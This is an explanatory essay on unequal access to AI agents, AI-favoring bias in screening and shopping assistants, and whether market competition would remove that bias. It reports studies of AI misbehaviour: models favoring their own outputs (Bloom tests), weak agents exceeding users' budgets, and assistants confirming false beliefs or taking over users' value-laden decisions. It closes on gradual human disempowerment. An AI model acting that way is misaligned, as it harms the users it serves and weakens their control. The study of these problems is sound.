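A person delegates to AI willingly if she would still want to when no rival used AI and no evaluator favored it, and under pressure if she does so only because of what others do. She can have both motives, and usage figures can't separate them. Asking people for their reasons helps a little, but someone who says AI "saves time" may need to save time only because she now has to send 50 applications.

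Researchers could adapt the questions that Bursztyn and colleagues asked about social media by asking job seekers how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, first alone and then along with everyone applying for the same jobs. In the contest where everyone uses AI, someone who pays $30 for it would want $37 to stop alone but would pay $30 for everyone to stop. Someone who saves $10 by using it would want $77 to stop alone and would still want $10 if everyone stopped. Both would want payment to stop alone, so only the second question shows which of them is under pressure to use AI.

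An employer could also tell a random half of applicants that a person will read every application and the other half that an AI model will screen them first, and then handle each group's applications as described. If the job site recorded who used its writing tool, as Freelancer does, the difference in AI use between the two groups would show how much of that use is a response to screening. Applicants who still used AI for a human reader might be doing so for convenience, or because they expected their rivals to use it. To separate those motives, the employer could vary what it tells applicants about how many of their rivals use AI.

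## Who has a capable AI agent, and how much does it matter?

People who use AI agents don't all have equally good ones. Suppose the potter has a free agent on her phone haggle with her clay supplier, while the supplier uses the most capable model on the market. She has AI assistance, but she may still pay too much for clay because her agent is less capable.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) describes three ways people's access to agents can differ: availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all, which requires that she can afford it, understand it and use it in a language she knows. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it behaves toward others and which outside systems it can use. An agent that can't log in to the supplier's website can only give the potter advice. Quantity is the number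 of agents someone can run at once.

Extra agents are worth much more for some tasks than for others. Suppose quotes for a bag of clay are spread evenly between $20 and $30, and each agent brings back one quote. The lowest of n quotes will be, on average:

lowest quote = 20 + 10/(n + 1)

One agent finds clay for $25, nine find it for $21 and 99 find it for $20.10, so going from nine agents to 99 saves only 90 cents. In a large lottery, though, someone whose agents enter 99 times is about 11 times as likely to win as someone whose agents enter nine times.

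### What changes when agents compete?

Earlier digital tools mostly helped people do their own work. If a potter's rival buys a better spreadsheet program, her old one still adds up her costs correctly. But if her supplier switches to an agent that bargains better, she pays more for clay even though her own agent works as well as before. Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technology because they compete directly in this way and because people can direct many of them at once.

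Neither feature is entirely new, since stock-trading algorithms and the bots that book driving tests also compete with one another. But each of those programs does one narrow job, while the same language model can negotiate the price of clay, apply for jobs and dispute a bill.

How much a quality gap matters also depends on whether the agents are competing. An agent that fills in a tax form correctly is good enough, whatever agents other people have. But when two agents bargain over a fixed sum, the person with the weaker agent can end up with less, even if that agent is good.

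### How much was a stronger model worth?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

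Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market was real, an all-Opus one whose 186 deals were worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which one it was after answering a survey about all four.

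| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was $20.05, so a better agent was worth about 13% of the price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. Some differences were much larger. One employee's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

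The two price effects almost cancel out when both sides upgrade. If two people with Haiku would agree on $20, the seller can get $22.68 by switching to Opus. Once the buyer switches too, the price falls to $20.23. If Opus costs more than Haiku, both people pay more for their agents and trade at nearly the same price, as in the adoption contest, though they may still gain from completing more deals.

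People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, a statistically significant result would have required 20 to prefer Opus, so some may well have noticed a difference. But these participants could compare results from all four markets, while the potter would see only the deal her own agent made.

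Random assignment makes it unlikely that Opus users did better because they had nicer things to sell. Anthropic also compared each person's results across markets, which makes a small sample more informative. But the participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded inexpensive used goods with colleagues, so the price gaps could be quite different among strangers or businesses. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Everyone had an agent, so the experiment can't show whether a weak agent is better than none.

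### Does the stronger model always win?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. To measure the cost of a weak agent, they first had DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger negotiators, bargain with itself, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with one received 7% to 14% less.

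A seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage than the price. When GPT-3.5 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the seller, the average discount rose from 6.1% to 17.4% of the retail price. Suppose the potter lists a bowl for $50 and spends $40 making it. She would earn $6.95 with the smaller discount and about $1.30 with the larger one.

The weak agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. This overspending affected only buyers whose budgets were below the retail price. Zhu and colleagues set some budgets below the seller's cost to test whether agents would walk away. Agents for buyers with larger budgets tended to settle early and got smaller discounts.

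All of these models are now old, and studies of newer ones disagree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates supply-chain deals, GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, mainly by holding out longer. The two models always reached a deal and together captured about 97% of the possible gains, so the weaker model's user would still get a deal, but with a smaller share of the gains.

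*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained, although larger Gemini models tended to do better. Buyers did worse against a monopoly whichever model they used. If only one supplier delivers clay to the potter's town, a better agent may not help her much.

### How much depends on the user?

Two people with the same model can also get very different results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry, one set for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants tested their instructions as often as they liked and earned a bonus based on how much their agents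 got. Everyone had the same goal and the same facts.

People's results varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated for them as when they negotiated with each other directly. If agents made everyone equally good at bargaining, only the model's randomness would separate their results. But participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation and a numerical representation of their instructions explained 63%, while better models made little difference.

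The agents had no information about who wrote their instructions, but the writer's gender and personality still helped predict the results. Some of these patterns reversed those found in human negotiations, so an agent could help someone who usually bargains badly in person. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

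In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they started with higher asking prices. This doesn't necessarily contradict the car experiment, since aggression may be a poor strategy. MIT Sloan describes an international contest in which cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones.

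The agent's design may also explain some of the difference. In the car experiment, people had to write a whole bargaining strategy, while Anthropic interviewed its participants and turned their answers into instructions for their agents. If an interview can draw out what people want, the potter may not need to be good at writing prompts. But nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

Skill in using AI also mattered in an education experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026). Students with high and low grades gained about equally from access to AI, but those better at working with it gained more. Free access alone would not remove the disadvantage of being less skilled with AI.

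### Who can use an agent?

Most statistics count people who use any generative AI, including chatbots, so they are weak evidence of who has a capable agent. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The gap was widening. These estimates are based on adjusted data on the use of Microsoft's products and are less reliable than a good household survey would be.

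National income isn't the only factor in how many people use AI. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States.

Many people in poor countries couldn't use even a free AI agent, because they lack electricity, an internet connection or access to computing. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack at least one of the three.

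There is less evidence on agents specifically. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity that found more use of chatbots and agents in richer countries, but notes that there is little evidence on Chinese platforms. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) looked at agent configurations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Better-paid occupations tended to adopt agents more, although occupations requiring a master's degree or higher adopted them less than those requiring a bachelor's. The best predictor of adoption was whether current AI tools could do the work. Some low-paid workers may therefore go without agents because agents aren't useful to them yet, and cheaper subscriptions wouldn't change that.

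Small businesses are behind too. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports OECD figures showing that large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm. The gap between generations is almost fivefold. Basic chatbots are free, so price probably explains little of this gap. Skill and preference are more likely reasons.

Language limits AI use largely because models work worse in some languages. Countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. Microsoft partly attributes the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that work better in Asian languages, which suggests that developers can lower this barrier.

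Language can also be a price barrier. Developers often charge by the token, a unit of text such as a word or part of a word, and many models split text in less common languages into more tokens. If a negotiation takes three times as many tokens in Lao as in English, it costs three times as much at the same rate.

None of these figures show how many disabled people use AI, so the size of that gap is unclear. For them, the barrier may often be design. An agent could let a blind seller use a marketplace that doesn't work with her screen reader, but only if she can operate the agent and the marketplace lets it in. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that websites have almost unlimited discretion to block agents and often treat them as malicious bots. The marketplace could therefore block her agent however capable it is.

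### Can agents make things more equal?

Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people the help that mostly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent might challenge an unfair charge, compare contracts or handle complicated paperwork. Suppose people who can pay an adviser get a benefit they are entitled to 95% of the time, and people who can't get it 60% of the time. If a free agent raises the 60% to 90%, the gap shrinks from 35 points to five. A better agent for those who can pay would make little difference, because their success rate can rise by only five more points.

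Experiments support this for individual tasks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that giving people with different levels of education the same AI tool and basic training had a strongly equalizing effect. The AI was good at what less educated participants struggled with most, such as organizing an argument and writing fluent prose, which AI evaluators also tend to reward. Participants with more education still used the tool better, so some of the gap remained.

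The pattern was similar at work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers, while the most experienced sometimes did lower-quality work. Sharp and colleagues think this leveling effect might not last if agents took over whole jobs instead of assisting workers.

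Cheap, simple tools may be enough when the user isn't competing with anyone. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt affordable "small AI" for specific tasks and local languages. A small model that explains a government form in Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi, could be very valuable. But small models were among the weakest bargainers in tests by Zhu and colleagues, so a farmer relying on one could be at a disadvantage against a grain buyer with a frontier model.

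Sharp and colleagues cite rapid growth in ChatGPT use in low- and middle-income countries, which they attribute partly to people being able to use it in ordinary language. This growth is compatible with the widening gap that Microsoft reports. If use doubles from 5% to 10% in one country and rises from 20% to 28% in another, it has grown much faster in the first, but the gap has widened from 15 percentage points to 18.

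Better access to agents for most people could still make things worse for those without them. *Private Again* (2026) argues that agents can hide shoppers' identities, which prevents sellers from setting prices based on what they know about each person. Prices would then be more equal among people with agents, including those with little money, but sellers can still set personalized prices for people who shop for themselves. If the potter's browsing history shows that she has a large order due and has run out of clay, a supplier could charge her more than it charges an anonymous agent.

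## Would market competition remove the bias?

Gary Becker argued in the 1950s that competition erodes discrimination because discriminating costs the people who do it money. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination* explains that an employer who avoids certain workers has to pay more to get the same work done.

Suppose office workers each produce $30 worth of work an hour, with or without AI. Most employers avoid people who write without AI, so assisted workers earn $25 an hour and unassisted workers earn $22. A biased firm that hires only assisted workers makes $5 an hour on each of them, while an unbiased firm that hires unassisted workers makes $8. The unbiased firm can use the extra $3 to cut its prices or expand. As it hires more unassisted workers, it bids up their wages.

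How far the pay gap closes depends on how many jobs unbiased firms offer, as it does in Becker's model (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). If 20% of workers are unassisted and unbiased firms offer 30% of the jobs, the unassisted workers can all work for those firms, and the pay gap disappears. If unbiased firms offer only 10% of the jobs, half of the unassisted workers have to work for biased firms, which hire them only at lower pay. Becker expected some discrimination to persist. According to Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), he argued that its cost limits it, and he noted that monopolies discriminated more.

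Becker's employer knowingly gives up profit to avoid certain workers, but an employer whose screening model prefers AI prose gets nothing in return for the bias and should be glad to remove it. *A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market* (2016) concludes that competition eventually drives out firms that discriminate against a group but not firms that favor one. The usual explanation is that owners who enjoy employing their favorites will accept lower profits. Nobody enjoys a screening model's favoritism, so the result for firms that favor a group probably doesn't apply here.

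For competition to remove an AI-favoring bias, though, four things have to be true:

- The bias costs the user something.
- The user notices.
- A less biased alternative exists.
- Switching to it is cheap.

### What does the bias cost the user?

When two offers are equally good, a buyer loses nothing by choosing the AI-written one. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, both listings described the same item, so a shopper would have done just as well with either. A rival developer therefore couldn't win that shopper over by removing the bias.

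The buyer loses money only when the assistant's preference for AI prose outweighs a real difference in price or quality. Suppose the potter sells a bowl for $40 and a rival with an AI-written listing sells an equally good one for $43. A shopping assistant that treats AI prose as if it were worth $2 still picks the potter's bowl. An assistant that treats it as worth $5 picks the rival's, and the shopper overpays by $3.

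Now suppose the assistant makes many such choices, and the price difference is equally likely to be anything from $10 in the potter's favor to $10 in the rival's. If the assistant treats AI prose as worth b dollars, it makes the wrong choice in b/20 of cases and overpays by b/2 on average in those cases:

average cost per purchase = (b/20) × (b/2) = b²/40

| Value the assistant puts on AI prose | Potter's share of sales | Average cost to the buyer |
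|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $0 |
| $1 | 45% | $0.03 |
| $2 | 40% | $0.10 |
| $5 | 25% | $0.63 |
| $10 | 0% | $2.50 |

The potter's losses grow in proportion to the bias, but the buyer's grow with its square, because a small bias only changes choices between nearly equal offers. With a $2 bias, the potter loses a fifth of her sales, while the buyer loses an average of ten cents per $40 bowl.

In hiring, too, an employer has very little to gain from fixing a small bias. Suppose half of all applicants write without AI and an employer hires the top 10% by score. The scores are accurate except that unassisted applicants' scores are 0.2 standard deviations too low. Unassisted applicants then get jobs at about 0.7 times the rate of assisted ones, but the average hire is less than 0.01 standard deviations worse than without the bias.

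Buyers may also pay indirectly if sellers add the gate tax to their prices. But a shopper who switches to an unbiased assistant still faces the same prices, so this cost gives no individual shopper a reason to switch.

### Would anyone notice?

A shopper almost certainly wouldn't notice a loss of ten cents. If savings vary from purchase to purchase with a standard deviation of $5, the shopper would need to make about 39,000 purchases with each of two assistants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An employer has a similar problem because it sees how its hires perform but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

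*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) shows how ignorance of this kind can keep discrimination going. In the paper's model, new firms misjudge how much men and women contribute to profits. Those with a strong prejudice against women hire mostly men, earn less than they expected and eventually tend to close. But profits also vary by chance, so each firm takes time to learn of its mistake. Meanwhile, new prejudiced firms keep arriving, so the wage gap lasts. An employer that replaces its screening model every year might never use one long enough to learn what the bias costs.

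Developers and researchers could find the bias much more easily, using paired tests like those of Laurito and colleagues. Competition would then remove the bias only if someone published the results and buyers cared about them.

### Is there a less biased model to switch to?

Competition can help users even when every available model is biased, as long as the biases differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models from several drug companies. Each model favors its own company's drugs, but the biases cancel out on average. In one version of the paper's mathematical model, the user tests every provider and then picks the best. Once no provider can gain by changing its model, the user does almost as well as with a model that fully shares her goals.

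This result requires some weighted average of the providers' goals to come close to the user's. Suppose one shopping assistant treats AI prose as worth $3 and another treats human prose as worth $1, which is the same as valuing AI prose at −$1. Giving the first a weight of ¼ and the second a weight of ¾ cancels the bias:

¼ × $3 + ¾ × (−$1) = $0

If the assistants instead value AI prose at $3 and $1, every weighted average is at least $1. This case is more relevant because the models Żatuchin analyzed all favored AI text. When the shared bias is small, the result still holds approximately, but only for the user, because a bias that costs shoppers three cents a purchase can still reduce the potter's sales by a tenth.

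Less biased alternatives are easier to find for some uses than for others. Some accurate retrievers, such as BGE, have almost no source bias, so a search company could switch to one without making its results worse. In résumé screening, Xu and colleagues found that the bias grew with model size, perhaps because larger models are more sensitive to a style like their own. An employer that upgrades to a more capable model might therefore get more bias.

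### Is it cheap to switch?

Users may be able to reduce the bias without switching models. An added instruction reduced it in résumé screening, and a small adjustment to page vectors did so in search. Fixes like these take little effort and work to some extent even if every model has the same bias.

Even if a fix is cheap, someone must have enough reason to make it. A shopper who makes 100 purchases a year would save only $10 a year by avoiding a ten-cent loss on each. A marketplace that handles ten million purchases could save its customers $1 million, but if it charges sellers a percentage of the price, it earns slightly more when customers overpay. It would have a reason to fix the bias only if customers might leave for a cheaper marketplace.

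Customers who discriminate also aren't subject to the market discipline that employers face, according to the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For*. A firm that overpays for labor can go out of business, while a shopper who overpays for salad bowls loses only a little money. Becker's argument therefore applies better to AI models that screen job applicants than to those that shop for consumers.

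### How can discrimination survive competition?

In several economic models, discrimination persists even though firms compete. *An equilibrium search-matching model of discrimination* (Rosen, 1992) finds that discrimination can be the only stable outcome even when nobody is prejudiced. As Lang and Lehmann explain in a survey, workers in the model know how well a job suits them before they apply, but employers don't. If one group gets fewer offers, its members can't be as choosy and apply for jobs that suit them less. Employers learn that these applicants tend to be a worse match and start to prefer the other group, so the first group gets even fewer offers. When Lang and Lehmann fitted a related model to a 10% pay gap, all the jobs that white workers took lasted, compared with 56% of those that Black workers took.

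The potter could end up in this position if AI screeners kept rejecting her and she began applying for jobs she didn't really want. Even an unbiased employer might then find that unassisted applicants tend to leave early. But AI could also make assisted applicants the less choosy group, because their agents can apply for a hundred jobs at a time. Employers might then come to prefer unassisted applicants, if they could identify them.

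Prejudiced firms can also lower the wages that other firms pay. Lang and Lehmann describe a model by Black (1995) in which refusals by some firms make job searches more expensive for Black workers, who then accept lower pay even from unprejudiced firms. A 10% wage gap can arise when only 10% of firms refuse to hire them. In this model, however, prejudiced firms still earn less, so enough unprejudiced new firms could drive them out.

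Advertised wages remove the profit that attracts such newcomers. In the model of Lang, Manove and Dickens (2005), in *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, each firm advertises one wage and has to pay it to whomever it hires. Each worker can apply for only one job. When a Black and a white applicant are equally good, employers choose the white one, even if they wouldn't pay a cent extra to do so. Black workers therefore avoid jobs that white workers apply for, which leaves them with jobs that pay too little to attract white applicants. The two wages are related as follows:

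lower wage = higher wage × chance that a white worker's application succeeds

If each higher-wage job attracts one applicant on average, that chance is 63%. When every worker produces $30 an hour, white workers earn $17.46 and Black workers $11.04. Both groups earn less than they would without discrimination, and firms make more profit. The effect can disappear if the two groups are equally good on average and applicants' suitability for each job varies enough to prevent exact ties.

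This model fits AI screening well in one respect, because a slight preference for AI prose is most likely to decide near-ties. But the potter probably couldn't find jobs that AI-assisted rivals don't also apply for, since AI agents can apply for nearly everything. Lang and Lehmann conclude that disadvantaged workers tend to be paid less if they can keep to separate jobs and to be unemployed more if they can't, so we would expect her to spend longer looking for work. Being passed over by other employers could help her, however, because when people can apply for several jobs at once, an employer may prefer applicants who are more likely to accept an offer.

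She sets the price when she sells bowls, so she can also offer a discount. Taking $2 off a $40 bowl would cancel an assistant's $2 preference for AI prose. She would keep her sales but earn 5% less per bowl.

Low expectations can also make themselves come true, as Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show. Suppose a job is worth $1,000 to each applicant, but only people who have taken a bookkeeping course can do it well. The course costs different people anywhere from nothing to $1,000, spread evenly. Employers can't see who took it, so they give everyone a test:

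| Test result | Took the course | Didn't take the course |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 5% |
| Medium | 60% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

An employer that expects most applicants to be qualified accepts both high and medium results. The course raises someone's chance of getting the job from 30% to 90%, which is worth $600, so 60% of people take it. An employer that expects few to be qualified accepts only high results. The course then raises the chance from 5% to 30%, which is worth $250, so only 25% take it. Both employers turn out to be right, even if the two groups of applicants started out identical.

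Competition can't correct the lower expectation. When only 25% of applicants took the course, an applicant with a medium result has a 44% chance of being qualified. If an unqualified worker costs an employer as much as a qualified one brings in, any employer that hired this applicant would lose money on average.

AI screeners could start the same process if they made training less worthwhile for people who write without AI. As with the simulated careers, people can escape by starting to use AI, so the trap is more serious for those who can't or won't. Requiring employers to accept both groups at equal rates doesn't always solve the problem either. Coate and Loury show that employers might comply by lowering the standard for the disfavored group so far that its members have even less reason to train.

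### Has competition reduced discrimination in practice?

Several studies support Becker, though the effects they find are partial and slow. *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* (Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov, 2014) uses the fact that US states relaxed restrictions on banks at different times between the mid-1970s and 1994. Better banks made it easier to start new firms, which increased competition for workers. The researchers estimated racial prejudice in each state from how much rarer interracial marriage was in 1970 than the population's characteristics would predict. They compared the wages of Black and white men with similar education and experience.

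In the more prejudiced half of the states, deregulation eliminated about a third of the initial racial wage gap within five years, and a 10% increase in the rate of new incorporations reduced the gap by 2.5%. Deregulation had no such effect in the other half, as Becker's theory predicts.

Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, followed individual employers. In 2004, teams of white, Black and Latino men with equivalent résumés applied in person for jobs in New York City. White applicants got a callback or job offer in 31% of cases, Latino applicants in 25% and Black applicants in 15%. Pager could trace 139 of the employers, 33 of which had discriminated against the Black applicant. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36% of those 33 had closed, compared with 17% of the others.

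The difference remained after Pager adjusted for size, sales and industry, but discrimination may not have caused the closures. Managers who hire on gut feeling may also make other bad decisions. That explanation would apply less to AI screening, because well-run firms use it too.

Weber and Zulehner found a similar pattern among new firms in Austria between 1978 and 2006. Firms whose share of female employees was in the lowest quarter for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than those in the middle. Those that survived hired more women over time. But higher profits don't always lead to growth. Pager cites an earlier study in which manufacturing plants with more women were more profitable but showed no matching pattern of growth or ownership changes over five years.

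In all of these cases, some employers were less prejudiced than others, so competition could favor them. Employers may not differ in this way if most of them use models with the same bias. But an employer can replace its screening model without going out of business, so a visible and costly AI bias could disappear much faster than racial discrimination has.

### Have AI companies tried to remove it?

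At least one developer has measured a related bias. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic tool that automatically generates tests of a model's behavior. They used it to test 16 models for self-preferential bias by giving each model subjective decisions in which one option was connected to that model. The rates varied between models, which suggests that training can change them. According to Anthropic, Grok 4 strongly showed each of the four behaviors tested, including this one, in 43% to 70% of cases.

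Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models. Giving an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, more time to reason also reduced its bias, but only because it more often recognized a conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly. That wouldn't help the potter much, since a shopping assistant usually can't tell which model wrote a listing, and a shopper who wants a bowl needs the assistant to choose one. The tests also measured each model's favoritism toward itself, not toward AI text in general.

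Anthropic presents this work as safety research, not as a response to customers. There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has reduced AI-favoring bias because buyers or employers demanded it. Most of the commercial activity is instead among firms that sell to brands, such as Żatuchin's Rankfor.AI. Developers also have mixed incentives. A company that sells both screening models and writing tools could lose subscribers by removing the bias, since some applicants pay for AI help only to get past the screen.

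## Could the exclusion of unassisted people lead to a lasting loss of human influence?

If competition doesn't remove all of the bias, unassisted people could keep losing sales, jobs and readers for years. That would hurt them, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the influence of people as a whole. When a potter without AI help loses a sale, for example, it usually goes to another person who had AI help with the listing. Human influence would shrink only if the people who gain these sales, jobs and readers also stopped deciding things for themselves, and the loss would last only if nobody could reverse it.

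Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that both could happen as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit also co-wrote the original study of AI-favoring bias.

### Why might institutions stop serving people?

Companies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence people have from being needed may matter more. Employers need workers, shops need customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and beliefs and songs depend on people to pay attention to them and pass them on.

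In the US, pay for labor has been about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less and have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

Governments might change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "rentier states," which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to citizens because they need less tax from them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could become less responsive too. If it also replaced clerks, police officers and soldiers with AI, it would lose employees who can refuse an order.

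In the past, a cultural idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That safeguard wouldn't apply to an idea that AI can create and spread. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to favor cultural works that it can easily understand and pass on. The source bias of some search systems could be a small, early example.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, government and culture can do harm as easily as it can help a healthy system correct a failing one. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use their growing profits to win favorable laws and public approval, which would bring them more profits.

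Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the potter loses her income to AI and the government supports her with money from a tax on AI profits. She can buy clay again, but her income now comes from a government that no longer needs her taxes.

### From lost sales to lost influence

This account relies on AI being cheaper or better than people, so it doesn't need an AI-favoring bias. The bias could contribute through a chain of five steps:

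1. Unassisted people lose sales, jobs and visibility.
2. They start using AI or drop out, so most of those who remain act through AI agents.
3. What people buy, read and hire for comes to depend on what agents produce and prefer.
4. Companies, media and governments adapt to the agents instead of to people's own judgment.
5. People lose the means to reverse this.

The evidence gets thinner with each step. Experiments support the first step for product listings, though the size of the loss in real markets is unknown. Applicants feel pressure to use AI, but mostly for writing, which is far from handing their affairs to an agent. The fourth step has barely begun, although some firms already sell advice on appealing to AI systems. The fifth is a prediction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that in every scenario of this kind, evidence for one step doesn't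 establish the rest.

A simple formula shows why the third step matters so much. Let u be the share of decisions that unassisted people make, and h the share of assisted people's decisions that still follow their own judgment. Then:

share of decisions that follow human judgment = u + (1 − u)h

Suppose unassisted people, who make all their decisions themselves, go from making 50% of all decisions to making 10%. If assisted people still use their own judgment 95% of the time, the share of all decisions made by human judgment falls only from 97.5% to 95.5%. If they use it 40% of the time, that share falls from 70% to 46%. Excluding unassisted people therefore does little to reduce overall human influence unless assisted people leave most decisions to their AI agents.

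### How much judgment do people already hand over?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Such a team might win because it is more efficient, even if its work doesn't express what its human member values. The potter's rival, for example, might never call a factory glaze "hand-mixed" but might post an unread AI-written listing that does. An AI-favoring bias could let that listing win even if the team were no more efficient than the potter.

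The same paper has the best data on how far people give up their judgment to a model. Its four authors used Claude to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for the risk that the model would confirm false beliefs, make moral judgments for users, or take over decisions that depend on users' values. Two of the authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

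Each risk occurred in severe form in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common risk, false beliefs, was severe in 0.076%. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These ratings measure the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that users had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief, and in another 0.018%, that they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me."

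At face value, these figures suggest that assisted people still make nearly all of their own decisions. But the rating scheme counts help with low-stakes or technical tasks as no risk at all. If the potter let Claude write all her listings, those conversations would probably get the lowest rating, yet the chain above consists largely of such routine choices. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect someone who handed over a little more every week. On Freelancer, people submitted most AI-written cover letters with little or no editing, which suggests that they exercise less judgment in routine work. (They may have been happy with the letters, of course.)

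The risks also seem to be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They also became more common within the highest-risk topics, so a shift toward those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, including those in which they had come to believe something false. The exceptions were conversations in which they had clearly acted against their own values, which they rated much lower. People may therefore take back control when an agent does something they regret, but be much less likely to do so when it has changed what they believe.

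### What does the bias add?

Laurito and colleagues concede that AI could marginalize people even if it had no bias. For example, Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario from Critch and Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is faster.

Comparing two hypothetical worlds shows what bias adds. In one, AI offers win only on merit. In the other, buyers' assistants treat an AI offer as if it were worth $2 more than it is, so AI offers also win ties and near-ties.

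| True value of the human offer compared with the AI offer | Winner on merit alone | Winner with a $2 bias |
|---|---|---|
| $5 more | Human | Human |
| $1 more | Human | AI |
| The same | Each wins half the time | AI |
| $1 less | AI | AI |

The two worlds differ only in the middle two rows. If AI keeps improving, people eventually lose in both worlds, and the bias only makes it happen sooner:

years lost to the bias = size of the bias / yearly improvement in AI offers

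If AI offers improve by $1 a year relative to human ones, people who start with a $5 advantage keep winning for five years without the bias, but only three with it. If AI offers improve by $10 a year, the bias makes them lose out only about ten weeks sooner. Rapid progress would therefore leave the bias with almost no effect on when people lose out.

The bias matters most where AI stops improving at about the human level. For example, there is a limit to how clear a description of a salad bowl can be, so human and AI listings might remain equally good for decades. If evaluators chose on merit, people who write their own listings would keep half of the sales. If evaluators were as biased as those in the original experiment, these people would keep about a ninth, and they would have few better evaluators to turn to because of the shared taste that Żatuchin found.

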